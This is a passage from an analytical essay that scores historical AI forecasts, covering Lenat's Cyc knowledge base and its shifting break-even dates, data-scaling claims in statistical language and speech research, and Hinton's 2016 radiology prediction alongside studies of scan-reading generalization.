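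In his 1995 account, Lenat also restated the original plan as writing a million axioms, which would be enough for Cyc to start learning by reading from the mid-1990s. The target had been a million frames in 1987 and 100 million axioms in 1990. The 1995 version combined the first number with the second unit, and the result matched what the team had built. Even so, it is the version most favourable to Cyc, and it gives a clear test, because reading should soon have begun to replace hand entry once the million axioms were in place.

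### Bread, drink and starvation

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tried Cyc in 1994, when it held about half a million rules. He brought a list of questions but never got the chance to ask them, according to *CYC: Building HAL*, a University of New Mexico web page. Hal Finney explained in a 2001 mailing-list post about Pratt's report, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, that the questions were obviously far too hard for the system.

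Finney listed some of the gaps Pratt found. Cyc had the fact that bread is food, but nothing to rule out bread being a drink or to show that food and drink are normally different. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connecting hunger with starvation. Pratt later complained in *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (Stanford Magazine, 2002) that you could learn from Cyc that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that you die without food.

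The gap about food and drink matters most because the missing item is the kind of general rule that Lenat praised a year later for occupations. One axiom would have separated nearly every food from nearly every drink, but someone still had to think of it. Finney had the impression that most facts just sat in the knowledge base, and that an answer depended on whether someone had entered that particular fact.

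This was one short session with an early version, so it is weak evidence of what Cyc could do twenty years later. Finney doubted that the growth to 1.4 million assertions by 2001 would have made much difference. He also thought it a bad sign that Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, had apparently not invited Pratt or anyone else back to see the improvement.

A Pentagon test in 1998 went much better. Each team received 300 pages of specialist material to enter into its system and then a series of complicated strategic questions. By Cycorp's account, Cyc scored higher than the dozen other systems combined. Finney found this believable but didn't consider it a test of common sense, since the teams had entered the relevant material beforehand. Cyc's general knowledge may well have made that material easier to enter, which would be a benefit Lenat had predicted. But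 brittleness concerns cases nobody prepared for, and Pratt's session is better evidence about those.

### The break-even point moves

Lenat kept giving new dates and sizes for the stage at which Cyc would no longer depend on its own staff to type in facts:

| Year | Size at the time | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Not stated | Learning from language takes over in the mid-1990s, at under a million frames |
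| 1989 | 500,000 entries | Break-even at the end of 1994, at about 50 million entries |
| 1991 | Not stated | Break-even in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms | Great progress in reading and learning by about 2005 |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | As much knowledge as a typical person by 2007, at 100 million assertions, and everything people know by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | The initial knowledge is 95% complete |
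| 2016 | 15 million rules | The general knowledge is essentially done |

The 2001 plan relied on the public. Cycorp was about to release OpenCyc, a small free version of Cyc, and Lenat hoped that people on the internet would teach Cyc by talking to it. Talking would have been easier than writing logic, but it was still mostly a way to get more people to enter facts, and the forecast contains little about whether Cyc could learn without them. The public never supplied close to 100 million assertions, and Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

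In *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (Wired, 2016) also reported that he considered Cyc ready for the real world. If the initial knowledge was complete, Cyc should by then have been getting most of its new knowledge from reading. But the head of Lucid, the company selling Cyc, told MIT Technology Review that his staff interviewed experts, went through a client's documents, and put what they learned into Cyc. Builders of expert systems had worked in much the same way in the 1970s.

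*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reported that language software and games had sped up knowledge entry, but that people still checked every axiom by hand. Break-even allows for such checking, so the labour figures are more useful for judging whether Cyc reached it. Stanford Magazine put the total in 2002 at 600 person-years and $60 million, for 1.5 million assertions. *Cyc* (Yuxi Liu, 2025), a history of the project, gives 2,000 person-years and $200 million, for 30 million assertions.

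If all this labour went into entering knowledge, at 2,000 hours per person per year, each axiom took about 12 minutes up to 1995, two hours between 1995 and 2002, and six minutes after that. The fall after 2002 is probably the best public evidence that reading had started to help. But the two-hour figure suggests that these averages are unreliable, since the staff must have spent much of that period on software and contracts. The later assertions may also have been easier to write, for instance because a client had already written down its business rules. Cycorp has not published how many assertions came from reading.

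Cyc's growth rate also shows no sign of a take-off. Cyc grew from about 15 million rules in 2016 to 30 million in the early 2020s, or two to three million a year. The 1989 forecast implied ten million a year before break-even, when people were still expected to do most of the work. Liu concluded that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and given the dates, that is hard to dispute.

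Cyc did better at finding the relevant facts among millions, a problem that Dreyfus had expected to make the project fail. Lenat and Marcus explained that general-purpose reasoning is much too slow in a logic that can express anything people say in English. Cyc's engineers got around this by writing more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules, each fast at one kind of problem. In 2010 they switched off the most general one because Cyc ran faster without it. So Lenat was right that a system can hold extra knowledge that makes the rest easier to use. But people had to build those modules too, and the 1987 estimate of two person-centuries had covered only entering frames.

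### What the customers show

Lenat's strongest defence was that organisations paid for Cyc. Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its technology. The Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get a list with the reasoning behind each choice. In a project on insider trading, Cyc flagged a possible case after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, because it had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

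The insider-trading example illustrates Lenat's promise well, because a programmer writing a fraud detector might well not think of seating plans, but it is a single example chosen by the seller. Lenat gave something closer to a measurement in a 2019 talk, where he said that about 95% of the assertions Cyc used for the Cleveland Clinic's questions were in the knowledge base before the project began. If so, Cyc was reusing general knowledge heavily. But that count would include very simple assertions, such as that every patient is a person, which programmers could add to a narrow medical program in an afternoon. The test planned in 1985, of whether expert systems improved when connected to Cyc, would have provided better evidence, but Cycorp never published a systematic comparison of this kind.

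In *Evaluating CYC*, Ernest Davis (2016) inferred that the customers "must be reasonably well satisfied", since they had paid the bills for 30 years, but added that this means little without knowing how they used the system. Davis, a computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, reported that most AI researchers considered Cyc an elaborate failure. When they needed a store of everyday knowledge, they turned to almost anything else, including Wikipedia. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University is an exception. His group had used Cyc's way of representing knowledge for decades, and he told Marcus that Cyc was the first proof that symbolic reasoning could scale to significant portions of common sense. Marcus quoted him in a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, but himself considered Cyc neither a success nor a failure.

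Outsiders have trouble settling the matter because Cyc had no single task to be judged by, as a translation program can be judged by its translations. Davis thought that nearly everything in it was probably true, since people had written it by hand. Estimating how much is missing is harder, because nobody has a list of all common sense to compare it with. He suggested a test in which Cyc would reject impossible translations by Google Translate. The test would have been fair by Lenat's own standards, since his 1995 report included Bar-Hillel's box and pen among the puzzles that become trivial for a program with the right few facts.

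In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram described trying for years to get access to Cyc. He wanted to use it for problems such as working out how many marbles Mary has left after three of her seven fall down a drain. Lenat promised access several times but never provided it, and eventually admitted he worried that Wolfram would think Cyc was bogus. In 2019 Lenat proposed that they work together on a well-known set of pronoun puzzles, but nothing came of that either.

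The one public set of test questions connected with Cyc, called CycIC, is meant for evaluating other systems. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, Davis (2020) found 247 questions built on a single pattern, about whether something would be damaged when it hit concrete. Davis thought the set mostly showed that Cyc had a huge classification of things and "a random collection of inference techniques". Since the questions were generated from Cyc, a high score by Cyc would prove little.

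### The verdicts

The team did build a very large knowledge base. The 1987 plan called for just under a million frames, and by 2016 even the version that Cycorp licensed to researchers had 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. It is reasonable to count that input as delivered, though late and with about ten times the planned labour by the end. The outcomes fared worse:

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
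|---|---|---|
| New common-sense frames fall to about 0.1 per encyclopedia article | After a few thousand articles | No published figures |
| Staff enter the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia | 1993 | Not met |
| The knowledge base brings a significant increase in performance | About 1997 | Too vague to score |
| Entries grow to 5 million | Mid-1990 | Not met |
| Entries grow to 50 million, and Cyc learns more cheaply on its own | End of 1994 | Not met |
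| Learning from language brings human-level knowledge | About 2004 | Not met |
| Cyc has human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | Early 2000s | Not met |
| Nobody would buy a machine without common sense | 2015 | Not met |

The first forecast was precise, and testing it would have shown whether common-sense knowledge is finite. But the team moved away from working through encyclopedia articles, and in 2016 Davis was still asking whether the original 400 were any part of the goal. The continued growth of the knowledge base doesn't settle whether common sense is finite, because Lenat attributed most of the remaining work to specialist fields.

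Someone could judge the third forecast by the Pentagon test, which came only a year after the forecast's date. The forecast did not specify which performance would increase or by how much, so readers can disagree about whether it was met.

The two forecasts of human-level knowledge can be rejected without a benchmark. In 2001 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 100 million assertions to match a typical person, and two decades later it had less than a third of that. His estimate may have been too high, but Cycorp has published nothing to suggest that Cyc matched a typical person with fewer.

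The 2015 forecast was about computers in general, so common sense from a source other than Cyc would also have counted. In March 2016, MIT Technology Review still described common sense as a weakness of deep learning, the method behind the latest advances. Lucid was hoping to make an assistant less prone than Siri to foolish misunderstandings. People had kept buying computers and phones that lacked common sense, so the forecast was wrong about both machines and buyers.

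Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, came much closer a few years later. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed this approach in 1987, and in 2002 Lenat still argued that, until someone found a simple equation for thought, entering knowledge by hand was the only way to give a computer common sense. Wolfram suspected in 2023 that language models could generate a great many of the statements that people had typed into Cyc. If these models count as having common sense, they met the broader expectation behind the 2015 forecast, but late and by a different method.

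Lenat did not think language models fulfilled his forecasts. In their 2023 paper, he and Marcus called the models brittle and proposed combining them with a system like Cyc, which would supply explicit knowledge and reasoning that people can check. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. They blamed such errors on weaknesses in knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. A lack of knowledge can hardly explain this error, since ChatGPT had just stated the relevant fact.

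Someone also put Pratt's 1994 questions to ChatGPT. It answered the ones Pratt never got to ask Cyc, though a reader in the forum thread *AI humor of the day* was amused that it denied that San Francisco is west of New York.

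## What did statistical language researchers expect from more text and speech?

While Lenat's staff were typing axioms into Cyc, other researchers were writing language programs that used hardly any hand-written knowledge and instead counted patterns in recordings and text. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had insisted in 1969 that computers would recognise speech only once they had a native speaker's expertise in the language. A few years later, a research group at IBM worked from the opposite assumption. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the group's new mandate as "There's no data like more data", a slogan that people in the field usually credit to Robert Mercer, a member of the group.

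The slogan includes no amount, no date and no promise of common sense. Mercer was also modest in a 1993 article with Kenneth Church, which offered "broad (though possibly superficial) coverage of unrestricted text" in place of deep analysis of narrow domains. Church (2011) quotes the article in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, and recalls that researchers had been struggling with problems that seemed to need full human intelligence, and that funding had collapsed. His group proposed to work on simple tasks they could do, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb. That was a much safer forecast than Lenat's, and it came true. Bolder forecasts came later, when the web supplied far more text.

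### From rules to counts

In a rule-based system, a linguist writes down which words can follow which, while a statistical system estimates this from examples. The simplest kind uses n-grams, sequences of a fixed number of words. If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "tea" comes next 300 times, the program gives "tea" a probability of 30% after those two words. A speech recogniser combines these probabilities with estimates of how well each word fits the sound, so it can choose "cup of tea" over "cup of tee" without containing any facts about drinks.

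More text helps because most word sequences are rare. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word sequences, and a billion words of text can contain at most about one in 8,000 of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but many are good English. The program has to estimate the likelihood of those from shorter sequences.

This quantified Warren Weaver's old idea of determining a word's meaning from its neighbours. To choose between two senses of "pen", a program can calculate how many times more often each nearby word occurs with one sense than with the other, then multiply these ratios. In Bar-Hillel's story, "toy" and "John" would probably lead the program to choose the playpen, which is right. But his objection still applies, because the same words would give the same result if the pen were in the box.

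### A billion words, then two trillion

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were available online, while researchers still compared their methods on a million words or fewer. They tested how more text affected one task, choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". An advantage of this task is that any well-edited text contains the answers. A program can hide the word, choose one, and check its choice against the original.

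Banko and Brill trained several learning methods on up to a billion words. All kept improving, by roughly similar amounts for each tenfold increase in text, and none was close to levelling off at a million words, the usual amount. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their resources between improving algorithms and collecting text.

The advice was sound for that task, but the experiment only showed that more data helps when the text itself supplies the correct answers and the neighbouring words usually determine them. Banko and Brill noted that text often won't supply the answers. For example, hiding words in a sentence and recovering them doesn't provide the labels needed to train a program to detect sarcasm.

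In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google did something similar for translation, using up to two trillion words. Their system produced many candidate translations and used n-gram counts to help pick the most fluent, so this step needed text only in the target language. They used a crude method they called "stupid backoff". If a five-word sequence was missing from the counts, the program looked up the last four words instead and applied a fixed penalty. With little text this method was clearly worse than the best one available, but with enough text it was almost as good.

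Translation quality kept rising as researchers added text, as measured by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches ones written by people. Each doubling of news text added up to about 0.7 of a point, while each doubling of general web pages added only about 0.15. At the web-page rate, a thousand times as much text would add about 1.5 points. Part of the difference is probably that the test used news articles, which general web pages don't resemble much. These results are good evidence that more text improved one component of a translation system, and they also show that the size of the improvement depended on the kind of text.

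Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, generalised from results like these in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that problems involving people, such as understanding language, will not be solved by neat formulas like those of physics, and that the best approach was to learn from the huge amounts of noisy, unlabelled data that people produce anyway. In a post of the same title announcing the article, Pereira (2009) called data "the best ally we have".

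Halevy and colleagues' boldest claim was that, for many tasks, a billion or so examples would come close to a complete set. They granted that the number of possible English sentences is infinite, but thought that people care about only a finite number of distinctions. Minsky and Lenat had made the same claim about facts, with smaller numbers. Google already had a corpus of a trillion words, so Halevy and colleagues didn't have to wait for the data. But they said that such a corpus could provide a complete model for certain tasks only if researchers knew how to extract it. Working out how to use knowledge was an old difficulty, and it could take as long to solve as any other research problem.

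The n-gram counts that Google released to other researchers from the trillion words also had gaps, because Google left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times. This kept the files manageable, but it removed rare cases, on which a brittle system is most likely to fail.

The thesis is too vague to score as a forecast, because it has no date and "many tasks" could exclude any task for which a billion examples turn out not to be enough. But its practical advice can be judged. Halevy and colleagues were right to recommend unlabelled text, which is what large language models mostly learn from. They also held that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, but the systems that replaced n-grams had more data and were also far more elaborate.

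### What the next halving costs

In many experiments of this kind, error falls with data roughly according to the formula

error = a·N^(−b)

where N is the amount of data, a sets the overall level of error, and b determines how quickly it falls. To find out how much more data would halve the error, suppose that it takes k times as much. Then a·(kN)^(−b) must equal half of a·N^(−b), so k^b = 2 and k = 2^(1/b). When b is 0.3, halving the error takes about 10 times the data. When b is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times. (Researchers later fitted similar formulas, called scaling laws, to neural language models.)

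Each further halving of the error rate multiplies the data needed by the same factor. Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy can be illustrated by going from 20% errors to 2.5%. This takes three halvings, which means about 1,000 times the data when b is 0.3 and about a billion times when b is 0.1.

Even this is optimistic when a method will make some errors however much data it gets. A more realistic formula adds a constant for those errors. Church gives an example from comments that AT&T's telephone operators had typed in. Loaded terms such as "Mickey Mouse" were bad news for AT&T when they described AT&T, and good news when they described a competitor. Many popular methods gave each word a fixed weight and combined the weights, so they couldn't represent a word whose effect reverses depending on which company it describes. Ten times as many comments would have made the estimate of that word's weight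 more precise, but the weight would still have been useless.

Average error is also a poor measure of brittleness. If 1% of cases are strange and a program fails on all of them, its overall error could fall from 20% to 1% without any improvement on those cases. Test sets often hide this problem because researchers usually draw them from the same source as the training data.

### Moore's hours of speech

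The best dated record of what researchers expected from more data comes from speech recognition. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (2003), Roger Moore, a British specialist, asked how much speech a machine would need to match a person. He used another group's results for transcribing broadcast news. The recogniser got 33.3% of words wrong after learning from one hour of transcribed speech, 20.7% after 33 hours and 18.0% after 123 hours. Each tenfold increase in hours cut the error rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points, so Moore drew a straight line and extended it.

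For comparison, Moore estimated that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an eighty-year-old 150,000. Children recognise speech well by the age of ten, but the machine would still get 10–20% of words wrong after 10,000 hours. Bringing its error close to zero would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours according to one set of results, and 3 to 10 million according to another. He put this range at between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. He concluded that just asking for more data was no solution, and that the field needed a change in approach that would make error fall faster as data increased.

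His straight line was the more optimistic forecast, because it eventually reaches zero errors and the formula above never does. Leaving out training sets of under an hour, his figures imply a b of about 0.08 to 0.13. If b is 0.1, the recogniser that got 18% of words wrong after 123 hours of training would still get about 7.6% wrong after 700,000. Moore reported that people made about a tenth as many errors as machines, and with the same b, a tenfold cut would take more than a trillion hours. Both curves fit the data fairly well, so a handful of points up to 140 hours can't show which to use for a forecast thousands of times further out.

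Neural networks with many layers displaced the earlier statistical methods during the 2010s, which was the change in approach that Moore had asked for. In August 2017, according to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Microsoft claimed to have matched human transcribers on a standard test of recorded telephone conversations. Its system had learned from about 2,000 hours of such calls, which by Moore's estimates is as much speech as a child hears by the age of three or so.

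Second, the data also became available. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web, which is within Moore's lower range. A later version used about five million hours, within his higher range, although an earlier version of Whisper had generated the transcripts for four million of those hours.

OpenAI also trained a mid-sized version of Whisper on smaller shares of the data. On a range of English tests, its error fell from 30.5% with about 3,400 hours to 10.9% with about 54,000. Using the full 680,000 hours, 12.5 times as much, only lowered it to 9.9%. That last step implies a b of about 0.04, and at that rate halving the error again would take tens of millions of times as much data. A larger model might have made better use of the extra hours, and about a third of them were not English transcription.

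But the variety of the data did help with brittleness. OpenAI compared Whisper with a recogniser trained on audiobooks, a smaller and less varied collection. Whisper made as many errors as the other recogniser on a test of clear audiobook recordings, but about 55% fewer on other kinds of English speech.

More varied data has to include the speakers who are missing, though. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, report that speech recognisers do systematically worse on non-standard and marginalised varieties of a language, and trace this to how companies choose training and test speech. Another 100,000 hours of well-represented accents would do little for these speakers.

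Moore's forecast was therefore only partly right. He was right that the approach had to change. His estimate for the older methods remains untested, because nobody trained one on anything like that much speech. He was too pessimistic about the supply, since he called the quantity "fantastic" and a company collected it within twenty years. He was also wrong at first about what the new approach would look like. *There's No Data Like More Data*, an earlier version of the argument from 2001, called for "more structured models", but the networks that succeeded had less structure built in by hand. The 2003 version asked only for methods that make better use of existing data, which the field did develop.

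### The dates that specialists gave

Moore also surveyed other specialists at a 1997 speech recognition workshop, asking them to write down the year in which each of twelve statements about the future would become true, or "never". The results were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies saw them. Moore (2005) later published them with the answers to a second survey in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*. Further surveys followed every six years. The table combines figures from Moore and Marxer (2016), *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, and an update with the same main title, Moore and Marxer (2023).

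| Statement (median year given) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Most people book flights by talking to an automatic phone line | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| TV captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
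| Recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-grams | not asked | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |

The overall median forecast moved 18 years later over the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, so the specialists thought these abilities were further away at the end of the period than at the beginning, despite having more data and faster computers. The share of "never" answers rose from 17% to 28%. Between 2009 and 2021, the median moved only two years later, and the share of "never" answers fell to 2%. Only 21 people answered in 2021, compared with 127 in 2009, so the later optimism is weaker evidence than the earlier pessimism.

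Moore's first analysis used averages, which were 2056 in the 1997 survey and 2055 in the 2003 survey, so it missed the ten-year delay that the medians show. A few extreme answers can dominate an average, and one respondent in 2003 predicted that speech research would stop being needed in the year 10,000. In both surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead, a pattern Church had also noticed. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and added that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

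The predicted dates did not all move later for the same reason. Booking flights by voice became less likely because people preferred websites. By 2015, 41% of respondents thought it would never be the norm. More speech data would not have made that forecast come true, because it depended on what customers would choose.

The statement about human transcribers is closer to a test of ability. The 1997 group expected it to come true in 2020. If Microsoft's telephone test counts, they were too cautious by three years, and the later groups, who knew more, gave worse forecasts. But the respondents in 2021 still said 2030, so most of them evidently didn't count the test. The answer depends on whether the speech is a clear recording of one person or several people arguing in a noisy room, which the statement doesn't specify.

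Before neural networks took over, the specialists expected applications too soon from their existing methods, but they also expected those methods to last longer than they did. In 2003, 47% of them thought that most speech recognisers would never completely abandon n-grams, and 41% thought the same of hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce a short slice of sound. By 2021, nobody answered "never" to either question.

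Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, made two forecasts that are easier to score. According to Moore's timeline, Huang predicted in December 2015 that computers would understand people perfectly in less than five years. In January 2016, he expected speech recognition to reach parity with humans within three years, but added that "understanding is a different story". Speech recognition reached parity in 2017 on Microsoft's own test. Computers still did not understand people perfectly by the end of 2020, and no amount of transcribed speech was likely to make them do so, since even a perfect transcript still has to be interpreted.

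### Church's pendulum

Church had helped to start the turn to data, but by 2011 he thought it had gone too far. In his account, language research had swung between counting and theory every couple of decades. Counting was popular in the 1950s, theory in the 1970s, and counting again from the 1990s. For the 2010s he wrote "A Return to Rationalism?", asking whether the field would go back to theories of language like Noam Chomsky's. He admitted that he had described these swings the way he did to make a point.

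Church's stronger argument was that n-grams can't capture a connection between words that are further apart than the length of the sequence. In "The man who said that the neighbours were moving is arriving today", "is" has to agree with "man", eight words back. A sequence of three or five words ending in "is" doesn't include "man". Longer sequences are too rare for counting them to help much, and no realistic amount of text would fix this. Church conceded that attempts to handle unusual long-distance connections had so far caused errors in more sentences than they fixed. But he expected the easy gains to run out within a generation, after which researchers would need linguistic theory.

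He made two forecasts specific enough to check: that machine translation research would use "richer and richer linguistic representations", and that stress would soon become important in speech recognition. There was some evidence for the first, as translation researchers were already adding grammar for pairs of languages with very different word orders, such as English and Japanese. He illustrated the second with "politics" and "political", where the position of the stress changes the pronunciation of the "l" and the "t". Speech recognisers in 2011 made little use of this.

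Translation soon moved in the opposite direction. From the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced the statistical systems, and most had no grammar written into them. They learned from examples to connect distant words. The linguists Divjak and Milin (2025) observe that large language models now succeed at a wide range of tasks without relying on the abstract categories that linguists had long taken for granted. The models represent language as long lists of numbers, which are rich but mean very little to a human reader. If current speech recognisers use stress, they learned to do so from recordings, and their builders did not need the phonology courses that Church recommended.

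His forecast of a return to linguistic theory therefore did not come true. Another method handled the connections that n-grams cannot capture, which he had thought would require linguistic theory. He had correctly identified a fault that more data alone would not fix, but he assumed that the fix would have to come from linguists.

A blog post of reading notes on the essay, also titled *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, quotes a later remark, apparently Church's own, that this was "not exactly a prediction, but more of a plea for inclusiveness". The remark fairly describes much of the essay, which is largely about what students should learn. But the sentence about machine translation begins "Going forward, we should expect", which readers in 2011 would reasonably have taken as a forecast.

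## Did more experience make scan-reading and self-driving systems dependable?

A mistake in reading a medical scan or driving a car can kill, while a mistake in speech recognition or translation usually just wastes a little time. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton and Tesla forecast that experience would make machines dependable at these riskier jobs too. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted when machines would reach that point in reading scans. Tesla estimated that self-driving would require about six billion miles of experience.

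### Hinton's forecast and his defence

At a conference in Toronto, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists now, comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it was going to get a lot more experience, though he added that it might take ten.

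Gans, an economist in the audience, found the argument compelling and recalled that the other speakers on stage did not object. He later distinguished Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from the advice to stop training people. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work.

Hinton's advice was bad, and the shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools had followed it. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs that May, and the average salary had reached $571,000.

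Hinton has defended the prediction more than the advice. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He conceded more in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He recalled predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", and called this a bad prediction for two main reasons. Doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans.

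Both reasons explain why radiologists still have jobs, but not why they still read the scans. If software read scans better than radiologists do, a rise in the number of scans would mean more work for the software.

Hospitals have had a motive to automate scan-reading. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) reports that, in a study of 2.9 million outpatient scans, the wait between scan and reading grew by 27% from 2023 to 2024. The economist David Cutler and colleagues argued in 2026 that falling use of imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists. But *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the reply that they had relied on data ending in 2016, and that CT and MRI use has risen substantially since.

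### How much experience did the software get?

Hinton assumed that a network would train on far more scans than any person could see. CheXNet, released in 2017, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the model detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Most research systems had much less to learn from. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of several hundred studies, found that the median study used 460 patients and about 2,000 images. A radiologist who reads, say, 50 patients' scans a day would see that many patients in under two weeks. Only 12% of the studies took their data from more than one hospital. The review mostly covers older work, but the six newer studies examined in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) were also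 small, with 144 to 1,271 cases for development and internal testing. Hospitals hold vast numbers of scans, but a network of this kind needs examples that experts have labelled, and there may not be many for an uncommon condition.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI devices by early 2026, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Mousa explains that most look for a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist would need to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

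These products are a poor guide to what the newest models can do, because a developer who retrains a model needs new approval, and the market therefore lags behind the research. But these products were what hospitals had when the ten years in Hinton's forecast ended.

### What happens at a new hospital

Scanners, settings and patients differ between hospitals, so a scan-reading system encounters unfamiliar cases as soon as another hospital installs it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect with chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They trained one network on each collection and one on both, then tested all three on new X-rays from the same two sources and from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

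Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

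When Zech and colleagues mixed the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays, the network trained on both scored 0.931, far higher than it scored on either hospital's X-rays separately. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH ones, so a network can predict pneumonia fairly well just by identifying the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Another network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two.

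The team then tested this explanation with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on a mix of X-rays from both, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

A second hospital's X-rays gave the network more experience, but what it learned from them was partly a shortcut that works nowhere else. Training on both collections hardly changed its scores at NIH or Mount Sinai. The network may also have learned something useful, since it scored higher than both other networks in Indiana. But only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the margin of error is wide.

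Later reviews found that accuracy often drops on outside data, usually modestly. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* describes a Johns Hopkins review in which more than 80% of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, 24% of them substantially. *Radiology artificial intelligence* reports that, where a direct comparison was possible, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Suleman and colleagues report a median AUC loss of only about 0.03.

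A hospital could live with a loss of 0.03 if it knew in advance that this was what it would get. One fracture detector in the review by Suleman and colleagues still caught about 85% of fractures when researchers tried it on older trauma patients, but the share of healthy necks that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. It therefore raised five times as many false alarms, 30 per hundred patients without a fracture instead of 6. (The test included only 50 such patients, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

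Some evidence also suggests that detection worsens more for uncommon conditions. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* compares controlled tests with routine use, where commercial systems were about 8% less able to detect bleeding in the head overall and 14% less able to detect epidural haematomas, one of the rarer kinds.

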